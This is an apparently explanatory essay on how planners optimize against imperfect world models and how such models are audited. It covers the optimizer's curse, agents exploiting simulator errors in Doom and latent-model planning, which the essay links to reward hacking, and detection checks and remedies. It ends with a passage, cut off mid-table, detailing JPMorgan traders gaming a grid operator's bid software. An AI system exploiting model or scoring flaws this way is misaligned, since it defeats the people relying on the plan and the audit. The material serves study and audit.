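# Who builds and who audits the world models that planning AI systems optimize against

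## World models, planners and the people who check them

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. A planner searches for the actions that score best according to that model. Grid operators and robot makers rely on versions of this pair, and AI researchers now train world models on video, sensor logs and text. A planner compares many options and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about the plan. How far to trust the result depends on who built the model, who checked it, and what they checked it against.

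### A depot that plans by simulation

At a parcel depot with thirty vans, a program might draft a few hundred delivery schedules every night, simulate the next day under each one, and give the dispatcher the schedule with the highest predicted profit. The simulation contains a road map, travel times by hour, the minutes a driver spends at each door and the legal limit on working hours. It computes the next state from the current state (where the vans and parcels are) and an action (van 12 goes to the hospital first). The simulation is the world model, and the program that drafts and compares schedules is the planner. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, draws the same boundary by excluding goals, rewards and policies from the world model, although they use its predictions.

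They also separate models that predict a single step from models that can simulate many steps in a row. The depot needs the second kind. A travel-time model that is accurate for the next fifteen minutes can still drift badly over a ten-hour shift, because each prediction starts from the previous one and inherits its error.

The depot's engineers could write the simulation from theory, using distances, speeds and a queueing formula for the loading dock, or train a neural network on two years of GPS logs. An outsider can read the assumptions of a written model directly. Chu and colleagues count Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as world models of this sort, explicit enough for people to inspect and revise. A learned model stores its regularities in numerical parameters, so an outsider mostly has to feed it inputs and compare the outputs with something else. Many working models mix the two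 approaches. Engineers write the equations, then adjust the constants until the output agrees better with past records. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this step calibration.

The depot can also use the finished model in two ways. It can run the simulation each night to plan the next deliveries, or its engineers can run it millions of times in advance to train a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, if a van is twenty minutes late, the policy might give its last six parcels to the nearest other driver. Once the policy scores well, the engineers install it and may switch the simulation off. If someone later fixes a mistake in the model, the next nightly plan will reflect the fix, but an installed policy won't until someone retrains it.

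Even this small system involves several parties. A software firm builds the model. A telematics company supplies the travel times, and NASA's definition counts any data that go into a model as part of it, so the supplier is in a sense a builder too. The dispatcher uses the model, and an auditor may examine it, though many depots would have no auditor. A bad schedule harms the drivers who overrun their hours and the customers who wait, neither of whom chose the software. One party can hold several of these roles. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) worry about public agencies that depend on the same vendor to build a simulator and to validate it.

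### Verification, validation and audit

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a model matches its own specification. If the depot's contract specifies four minutes per doorstep and the code contains forty seconds, anyone with the contract and the code can find the fault. Validation means comparing the model's output with measurements of the world. If the code contains the specified four minutes but drivers in a district of tower blocks need nine, finding the error requires delivery times from a stopwatch or GPS log.

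A model is always validated for a particular use. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use", and NASA's definition is nearly the same. The Pentagon's statement of intended use covers the class of problems, how the user will apply the model and the kind of output the user wants. NASA also defines a domain of validation, the region of inputs within which the model's responses compare well with the evidence. Suppose the depot's engineers validated their simulation on weekdays with 80 to 120 stops per van. The simulation may work well for next year's fuel budget, but the evidence doesn't cover a Sunday schedule with 170 stops, and the code will still return a profit figure for one. This problem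 is worse with a planner than in ordinary use, because the planner picks the inputs and its search can leave the validated region unless an engineer builds in a limit.

The evidence that a model is valid needs checking, because "validated" can mean that the model agreed with another model. NASA's standard allows a model's results to be compared with the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulation, and calls whichever is used the "referent".

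A builder can carry out verification and validation alone. In an audit, someone other than the builder examines the model and reports to someone other than the builder. A consultant who is hired by the software firm and reports only to that firm is not an auditor in this sense. The Department of Defense partly separates these roles. Its instruction distinguishes the developer from a validation authority, which judges accuracy, and an accreditation authority, which approves the model for a specific use. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how simulations represent foreign forces, so an armed service cannot decide by itself how strong its simulated enemy is. Each service does, however, have the final say on how simulations represent its own forces.

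### The optimizer's curse

Even an unbiased model tends to overestimate the value of a plan chosen for its high estimate. Suppose all the depot's candidate schedules would earn the same, and the simulation's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of £10 per van per day. The estimate for a randomly chosen schedule is right on average, but the schedule with the highest estimate is the one with the largest error, because the true values are equal.

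The average size of that error is the standard deviation times the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, a rule that Arbuzov (2026) states in *Decision System Engineering*, a general model of selection by fallible judges. The expected maximum is

$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

a case of the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). Here $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ the probability that a draw falls below $x$, so the integrand weighs each value $x$ by the chance that one draw lands there and the other $n-1$ fall below. The integral comes to 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best-looking of 10 schedules therefore carries an overestimate of about £15, the best of 100 about £25 and the best of 1,000 about £32, although every schedule earns the same.

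James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. It does not depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the short proof. Write $v$ for true values and $\hat v$ for estimates, and let $i^*$ be the option with the best estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i'}\;\ge\;\hat v_{i'}-v_{i'}.$$

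The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $i'$, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages to zero, so the average disappointment on the left cannot be negative.

Equal true values are the worst case because the search has no real differences to find. If the true values also vary, with the same standard deviation of £10, the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}$, or about £14, and the best of 100 looks £35 better than the average schedule. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences and half from error, so on average half of that apparent advantage is real.

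| Schedules compared | Overestimate if all are equally good | Apparent advantage if true values vary as much as errors | Real part of that advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £15 | £22 | £11 |
| 100 | £25 | £35 | £18 |
| 1,000 | £32 | £46 | £23 |

The wider search does find better schedules. It also widens the gap, in pounds, between what the dispatcher expects and what the depot earns.

Smith and Winkler illustrated this point by simulating the disappointment for three options whose true values lay a fixed distance apart. For a distance of one standard deviation, their 2006 paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the figure to 0.54 after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants, an outside reader, pointed out an error in the simulation. The general argument still held, but the error had made the curse look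 milder than it is.

Their remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule. For the depot, that means halving every apparent advantage. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. The depot can learn the size of its model's errors only by comparing past predictions with past earnings, so this remedy also depends on validation.

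Halving every advantage doesn't change the order of the schedules, so under these assumptions the curse makes the forecast less accurate, but the dispatcher would still run the same schedule. Errors that all schedules share, such as a wrong fuel price that adds the same cost to each, don't change the ranking either. Smith and Winkler show that positive correlation between errors reduces the disappointment.

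A planner makes worse choices when its model is less reliable about some plans than about others. Suppose the true values of familiar and unusual schedules have the same average and a standard deviation of £10, while the model's errors have a standard deviation of £5 for familiar schedules and £20 for unusual ones. The real share of an apparent advantage is then $100/(100+25)$, or 80 per cent, for a familiar schedule and $100/(100+400)$, or 20 per cent, for an unusual one. The planner will choose an unusual schedule that looks £40 better than average over a familiar one that looks £20 better, even though the unusual one is really only about £8 better and the familiar one about £16 better.

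### Why average accuracy is weak evidence

Buyers who ask how good a model is are usually told its average error on past data. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct a case in which that error is tiny but the chosen plan is worthless. Applied to a depot, let $t$ be the share of a driver's legal hours that a schedule fills. Profit rises steadily to 100 at $t=0.99$, then falls to zero at $t=1$, because any delay on a fully booked day pushes the driver over the legal limit. Engineers gather unlimited data, spread evenly over all values of $t$, and fit a straight line through the origin. The mean squared error is about 33, so the typical error is less than 6 on a scale of 100. The planner chooses $t=1$, where the line predicts a profit of 99.5 but the actual profit is zero.

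More data would not help, because a straight line cannot fit a curved relationship. A second model fitted to fresh data would be the same line and would lead to the same plan. Flexible models have this problem too, because the methods that stop them from fitting noise also bias their estimates where data are sparse, and an optimizer can select for that bias.

Experiments also show that a learned world model can become more accurate without becoming more useful to a planner. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training a model for a simulated block-pushing task and tested it after each pass through the data. The first pass cut one-step error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90 to 94 per cent. Error kept falling over the next four passes, but the correlation between error and planning success across fifteen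 saved versions of the model was −0.010. The test could not detect differences of a few percentage points, so it may have missed small gains. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports a starker case from a navigation task, in which the version with the best one-step accuracy was the worst of three at long-range planning. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, which may explain part of the result.

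Researchers often judge a plan with the model that produced it. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from ten years of *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision against it and reported an improvement. Fifty-three of them used a model as evidence for the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had generated the plan. Twenty-five defended the result by citing predictive accuracy.

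To see how large the resulting error could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data arranged so that no rule could beat random placement. The usual method produced estimated employment gains of about 60 per cent. Published studies of refugee matching report gains of 22 to 75 per cent. Those gains could still be real, and one of the research groups answered the critique with new estimates that do not rely on a model, which Bastani and colleagues accept as rigorous evidence of a benefit. Such estimates use the real outcomes of past cases in which a randomized decision happened to match the new plan's choice. They are noisy when there are many possible decisions and few matches. The depot could get comparable evidence by choosing at random between the planner's schedule and the old one each morning for a few months and comparing the takings.

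An auditor of a model that feeds a planner therefore needs evidence about the plans the planner selects, beyond the model's record on ordinary days. Five questions bring this to bear on a particular model:

1. Who builds the model, and who supplies its data?
2. Who audits it, and to whom does the auditor report?
3. Against what evidence does the auditor check it: measurements of the world, another model, or the builder's own results?
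4. What does an optimizer, human or machine, do with the model's errors, or what could it do?
5. What follows when the model fails, who bears the loss, and who has to put the model right?

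## How planners exploit errors in learned world models

The laboratory is the easiest place to measure how an optimizer exploits a model's errors, because researchers can run the same plan in the model and in the environment it imitates, then compare the scores. Most of these environments are video games or robot simulations, so the failures don't hurt anyone.

### An agent trained inside a copy of Doom

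In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a scenario from the video game Doom without letting it play the game. Monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

They first recorded 10,000 games of random moves. One neural network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers and the player's move. The predictor could then stand in for the game. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a small policy, with 1,088 parameters, that survived as long as possible in this imitation. The researchers ran the policy in Doom only after this search.

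In early runs, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that put it out, and neither tactic works in Doom itself. The predictor had learned from random play, and the search had found movements whose results it predicted wrongly in the agent's favour. The policy also received the predictor's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

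Ha and Schmidhuber used randomness to make the simulation's errors harder to exploit. The predictor outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and the simulation draws a frame from it. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran each policy 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in Doom |
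|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model is almost deterministic. It never samples the outcomes in which a fireball forms, so the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. A policy can score close to the maximum in the model without learning to dodge, but in Doom it does slightly worse than random moves. Higher temperatures bring the fireballs back and make them erratic. An exploit that depends on the model responding to a movement in one exact way then fails, because the next random draw changes the response, but avoiding fireballs still works. Too much randomness kills the agent at random and leaves it little to learn from, so its score in Doom drops again at 1.30.

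The scores in the model fall steadily down the table, so no one could tell from them that 1.15 is the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only because they had the real game to test against.

Hand-written simulators can be exploited too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes the Doom case alongside a hide-and-seek experiment in a conventional physics engine, where the seekers learned to surf on boxes and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls. A programmer can rewrite the faulty rule in such an engine, but repairing a learned model usually requires collecting new data and retraining it.

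### When more search makes a worse plan

Eight years later, much better world models still have this weakness. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested three models released by other research groups. These models compress a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how actions will change it. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and a plan's score is the distance between its predicted end state and the goal's latent state, so lower is better. In a task called Wall, for example, an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in another room. A plan has 25 actions in five blocks of five.

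The planner is the cross-entropy method, a standard search procedure:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
4. Move and narrow the distribution to fit those 30.
5. Repeat for 30 iterations, then return the mean of the final distribution as the plan.

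This loop never interacts with the environment, so the optimizer's curse applies to the 30 survivors. Each iteration draws its new candidates from around those survivors.

For 148 Wall problems, Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every iteration, using the task's own simulator as the real world. The share of problems solved rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 iterations it was 0.28. In all 61 problems where they could compare a late plan that failed with an earlier one that had worked, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

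They also measured what share of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the simulator. On average, this share fell from 85 per cent at iteration 10 of the search to 44 per cent at iteration 20. It is the same quantity as the "real share" of a depot schedule's apparent advantage.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it doesn't. The term comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to fool a model. For instance, Tian and colleagues optimized a mosaic of colour blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. To calculate a planner's adversarial rate, they take the problems that its plan solved at some iteration and find the share that its final plan fails to solve. Across thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, the rate ranged from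 0 to 68 per cent, and it was at least 14 per cent in seven of them.

Gradient-based planners, which adjust a plan in small steps that each improve its predicted outcome, have similar trouble. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The executed plan's distance from its target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, but was 23.4 after ninety. Over those ninety steps, the gap between predicted and executed distance nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

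Liu and colleagues then tested whether the model could still tell good plans from bad ones. They executed eight recorded action sequences and eight plans from the gradient search from each of 300 saved positions. The model's ranking of the recorded sequences correlated at 0.41 with their true ranking. For the optimized plans the correlation was −0.03, and the model picked the best of the eight 12.0 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for a random guess. Validating the model only on recorded behaviour would have made it look moderately useful and missed its failure on the plans that the search produces.

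### Reading the actions back

An obvious defence is to flag adversarial plans before anyone executes them. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on plans for Wall and for Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. They report the probability that a score ranks a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The model's predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example did no better than chance, and no other score exceeded 0.63. The search has already selected plans whose predicted futures appear to reach the goal, so those predictions contain little evidence of failure.

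Their alternative, the round-trip check, uses the fact that a plan comes with its actions. A small extra network learns from the training data to look at two consecutive latent states and infer the action that connects them. For each candidate plan, the world model goes from actions to predicted states, and the extra network goes back from those states to actions. If the plan asks for a large movement but the predicted states look like the result of a small one, the candidate gets a penalty. The planner then minimizes

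$$C+w\,\frac{s_C}{s_M}\,M,$$

where $C$ is a plan's predicted cost, $M$ is the average squared mismatch between its planned and inferred actions, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing $s_C$ by $s_M$, the standard deviations of $C$ and $M$ across the candidates, puts the two terms on the same scale.

The network infers only the sum of each block of five actions, because the models predict one state per block and many blocks lead from the same state to the same next state (for example, two steps left and three right, in any order). On a navigation task called TwoRoom, a network could predict the sum almost perfectly but predicted the individual actions no better than guessing their average. An earlier method that penalized mismatches in individual actions reached 0.64 on Wall, compared with 0.76 for the method that uses the sum.

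The check adds between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent to planning time and leaves the world model unchanged. The table gives, for each of the thirteen combinations, the share of problems that the final plan solves. MPPI is a related planner that averages its candidates, giving more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
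|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
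| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helps in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, though not much on Reacher, where the actions are joint torques that don't simply add up. It lowers success in five of the other six combinations, and Tian and colleagues advise against applying it to those planners.

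All of these are small simulated tasks, and the most dramatic case, Wall, results from faulty training data. The data pair each video frame with a stored position, but the same action moves the agent twice as far in the video as in the stored coordinates. The model learned from both and predicts only half the true change in position, an error that the search exploited with oversized actions. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success without the check rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 per cent. The original model's error on held-out data had looked normal, but anyone who compared the stored positions with the frames could have found the fault. Tian and colleagues trace no such fault behind the results on Cube and Reacher, so bad labels are probably not the only cause.

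### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

Could a sufficiently careful builder avoid the problem altogether? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mostly negative answer for a precise version of the question. Let $T$ be the world's true transition model, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and let $T'$ be the builder's approximation. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $T$, with later rewards discounted. The two transition models are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

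$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

Under this definition, the two policies' ranking in the model is the reverse of their ranking in the world. The definition doesn't depend on the size of the prediction error.

Suppose the parcel depot has a conveyor belt that earns £1 an hour until it breaks for good. The two policies are to run it always slow or always fast. In the world, the slow setting is safe and the fast one has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the belt each hour. In the model, these risks are swapped. Each hour's earnings count for 0.99 of the previous hour's. On the safe setting, the belt is therefore worth $1/(1-0.99)=100$. On the risky setting, its value $V$ satisfies $V=1+0.99\times0.99\,V$, which gives about 50.3.

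| Policy | Value in the world | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | £100 | £50.3 |
| Always fast | £50.3 | £100 |

A planner that relies on the model runs the belt fast and loses half the value, even though the model's probability of a breakdown in any single hour is wrong by only one percentage point. A test of one-step accuracy would need a lot of data to detect an error that small.

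The main theorem is that such reversals are unavoidable when the set of policies is large. A policy sets the probability of each action in each state, and the set is large enough if these probabilities can be changed even slightly in every direction. Each change affects the policy's value in the world and its value in the model. If the two values ever increase fastest in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the model ranks every pair of policies exactly as the world does. Any model that ranks policies differently from the world therefore reverses at least one pair, unless it rates all policies equal. This remains true if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

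The definition follows Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed measure of success. A depot has a reward problem if it pays drivers per parcel scanned when it wants parcels delivered, and a model problem if its simulation gets the traffic wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that one can restate any case of model exploitation as reward hacking by constructing a suitable false reward. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, if the reward depends only on the action taken and the policy ignores the state, errors about future states cannot change the ranking.

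The two problems also differ when there are only finitely many policies. Apart from degenerate cases, a designer can then always find an imperfect reward function that doesn't reverse the ranking of any two policies, but there is no equivalent guarantee for transition models. In the counterexample that proves this, every possible transition model ranks the three policies in the same order, so it doesn't show that a short list of policies is dangerous.

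A weaker requirement gives more useful results. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and tolerate a reversal as long as the two transition models don't both prefer their favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of next states. The effective horizon of a planner with discount factor $\gamma$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 steps for the conveyor belt. No intolerable reversal can occur if this horizon is no longer than

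$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=1$, a reversal worth one step's full reward, this simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$. With the belt's $\delta$ of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. At that horizon the two policies are worth £11 and £10, so the bound is exact. A safe horizon of 100 steps requires a $\delta$ of about 0.0001, so the model must be about a hundred times more accurate to plan roughly ten times further ahead.

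The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but it doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a search will find it. Both policies may be so bad that no planner would choose either. If every candidate's real-world value is within £1 of the best policy's, a reversal among them can cost at most £1. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes most robots as engineers usually model them.

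The safe horizon is hard to use in an audit because $\delta$ is a worst case over every state and action, including those nobody has tried. $\delta$ can also be large when the error hardly matters. If a model gives probability 1 to a van being at number 12, and the van is certain to be at number 14, $\delta$ takes its maximum value of 1, however little the difference matters.

### Remedies and what they cost

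Many defences estimate where the model is unreliable and keep the planner away. The usual estimate comes from an ensemble, several models trained on the same task, whose disagreement $u$ tends to be high where data are scarce. In the generic form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the planner replaces the reward $r$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

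where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *WOMBET* (2026) proves that a planner of this type maximizes a lower bound on the true return. The proof assumes that the disagreement is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. The ensemble can't confirm this by itself, because its members can agree and all be wrong.

Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors, and success on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.61. This required training four more predictors and still fell well short of the round-trip check. If the extra predictors learned from the same faulty positions, all five would have shared some of the error.

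The penalty can also make an agent miss better options. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, illustrate this with two slot machines, where the data cover only one, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the known machine forever, even if the other pays more. Ni and colleagues instead train the agent across the whole ensemble, treating each member as a possible world. The agent learns to try the unknown machine briefly and then settle on the better one. They use disagreement between ensemble members only to stop an imagined run when it becomes too uncertain. On 33 standard datasets, this method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven.

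Ni and colleagues' agent often used imagined runs of 64 to 512 steps. These long runs don't necessarily contradict the advice to plan over short horizons, because the safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, whereas Ni and colleagues report average results and cut runs short where the ensemble's predictions diverge. Their agent also has to experiment after deployment, which is harmless with a slot machine but can be dangerous with a truck.

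Another approach is to keep the planner close to recorded behaviour. The crude version limits each action to the range in the training data. This raised the success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but lowered it on Cube and TwoRoom. Only 3 per cent of the actions on Cube were out of range before the limit was applied, and the search could still combine in-range actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

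Liu and colleagues get better results by using a generator trained on recorded trajectories to suggest complete plans, and the world model only to choose among them. In the robot maze, this raised success from 67.6 per cent with gradient search to 78.7 per cent, with about one-eightieth of the computation. Adding five small gradient steps on each suggestion, with a penalty for moving away from it, raised success to 89.1 per cent. On a harder block-pushing task, the best version solved only 57.3 per cent of the problems, or 22.7 per cent with a different model. The generator also needs recordings that contain something close to a solution.

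Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan because the agent executes only part of it before observing its new state and planning again. Without the round-trip check, the cross-entropy method with replanning solved 88% of the Wall problems, but the standard procedure for that task also stops each search after ten iterations, before the plans deteriorate. Replanning helped less on Cube, raising success from 64% to 70%. Replanning also takes more computation and only works if the agent can recover from its first mistake.

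Replanning also doesn't help much when the goal is far away. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) found that models which predicted five steps ahead could guide actions reliably only towards targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53. A predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the range. Even when a planner used the real simulator as its model, its success rate fell from 92 to 41 per cent as the target moved from five to twenty steps away, so model error explains only part of the failure.

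For physical robots, better training data have produced some of the clearest gains. *VLAW* (2026) attributes the over-optimism of robot world models to training sets made up mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on few examples of a cup slipping will tend to predict that the robot keeps hold of it. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested this on 484 failed simulated attempts. A model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted something that looked like success for 80 per cent of them. Adding failures to the training data cut the figure to 38 per cent on average, and on a physical arm a similar measure fell from 90 to 33 per cent. Failures made by altering the actions in a given situation taught the model to distinguish success from failure far better than the same number collected by running the robot's policy.

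The most careful test on real hardware is in *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), which compares policies trained in a world model before and after the model was repaired with data from a simulator. Each policy had 200 trials, with the same object placements and in random order, and the operator didn't know which policy was running. The success rate rose from 46.0 to 76.5 per cent. *WorldSample* (2026) instead used fresh recordings from the robot itself and reports an average success rate of 82 per cent over five tasks, compared with 56 per cent for an established method of training on the robot.

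Training in a poor world model can also leave a robot no better, or worse. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a pen-collecting policy had a success rate of 72 per cent before training, 64 per cent after training in one world model, and 88 per cent after training in a better one instead. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the decline is only two successes and could be chance. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that scores in the model can improve while real success falls, and recommends using trials on the real robot to decide when to stop training.

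New data also go out of date. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits, so each improvement in the policy requires more recordings. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a way to choose what to record. The researchers deliberately trained policies to exploit the world model, ran them on the real robot and retrained the model on the results, repeating this seven times for a humanoid. This is an efficient way to find errors if the builder can risk running a policy that will probably fail.

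### What to test in an audit

An auditor should test the planner and the model together, with the same amount of search that the operator will use. The procedure of Tian and colleagues is small enough to be practical. The auditor runs the planner on about fifty problems, executes its plan after every iteration, and counts the problems that an earlier plan solved but a later plan didn't. If the planner can't produce usable intermediate plans, the auditor can instead use the ranking test of Liu and colleagues, which involves executing several of the planner's final plans from the same starting point and checking whether the model ranks them correctly.

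Auditors should state the search effort they validated, along with the model version and the range of inputs. On Wall, an auditor who tested single plans after 11 iterations would have reported a success rate of 0.56. An operator who then bought faster computers and ran 60 iterations would have got 0.28 from the same model, even though the predicted cost was lower. Testing only with replanning could also hide the problem, because later plans make up for earlier bad ones.

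Both tests need a place to run plans that may fail. Tian and colleagues had a simulator that defined the task, so its results were correct by definition. An auditor of a warehouse robot would need either the robot or another simulator, and would have to validate that simulator too.

Nobody appointed Tian and colleagues to audit these models, and no rule obliges the builders to act on their findings. An audit also depends on access as much as on method. Tian and colleagues could trace the Wall failures to the position labels because the research groups had released the models and the training data. For a similar audit of a planner sold as a closed product, the company would have to give its auditor the model, the data, the planner's settings and a place to run the plans.

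## People exploiting flawed models: two JPMorgan cases, 2010 to 2012

People also find plans that succeed because a model is wrong. Between 2010 and 2012, two scandals at JPMorgan Chase involved flawed models, and investigators later published the details of both. In California, the bank's power traders found bids that the grid operator's software wrongly treated as cheap. In London, a trading unit replaced the model that measured its risk, and the new model's estimate was half as large.

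### How California's grid operator chooses power plants

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) runs most of the state's wholesale electricity market. Each day, plant owners submit bids for the next day, and the operator's software looks for the cheapest set of plants that will meet demand. The most expensive plant selected sets the price for all of them, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn's summary of the case. The software is a planner whose world model consists of the owners' bids, which stand in for costs, and physical limits such as how fast each plant can change its output.

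A large gas plant can't run steadily below a certain output, so its owner submits two prices. The first covers an hour at that minimum output and can be up to twice the estimated cost. The second is a price per megawatt-hour (MWh) for anything above the minimum, and in 2010 it could range from −$30 to $750. An owner who bids −$30 is offering to pay the operator $30 per MWh to take the electricity.

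The operator may need a plant for the evening peak and have to keep it running through hours when the market price is below the plant's costs. To protect owners from this loss, the operator guarantees a minimum payment to any plant it switches on. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), gives an example in which a plant bids $50 per MWh, the market price is $30, and the operator adds $20. The guarantee covers the owner's bid, regardless of what the plant actually costs to run.

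### One hour at Huntington Beach

In 2010, a JPMorgan subsidiary controlled two old gas units at Huntington Beach, south of Los Angeles. They cost about $45 per MWh to run, while market prices averaged $30 to $35. From January to August the traders experimented with different bids, but the operator seldom switched the units on and the bank lost money. In September they began the first of the twelve bidding strategies in FERC's order. For one unit and one hour, with a market price of $33, it worked like this:

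1. The traders bid the maximum for the lowest stable output of 91 MWh. That was $8,199, or about $90 per MWh, twice the estimated cost of $4,100.
2. They bid −$30 per MWh for the other 134 MWh the unit could produce.
3. To the software, the full 225 MWh appeared to cost $8,199 − 134 × $30 = $4,179, or less than $19 per MWh. The same electricity would cost $7,425 at the market price, so the software selected the unit.
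4. The next day, the traders offered to buy back the 134 MWh for about 20 per cent more than the previous day's price, or roughly $40. The market price that day was usually lower, so the operator often accepted and told the unit to run at its minimum.
5. The unit then produced only the 91 MWh with the $90 price, and the operator owed the guaranteed payment.

An error in the guarantee formula made step 5 more profitable. The formula included a factor for the share of scheduled output above the minimum that a plant had delivered. When that factor was zero, the formula largely ignored the −$30 bids, which would otherwise have reduced the payment. It also paid the full $8,199 without subtracting what the plant had already earned on the market for the same electricity.

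| One hour, market price $33 on both days | Unit runs as scheduled | Buy-back, guarantee tops up to the bid | Buy-back, flawed formula |
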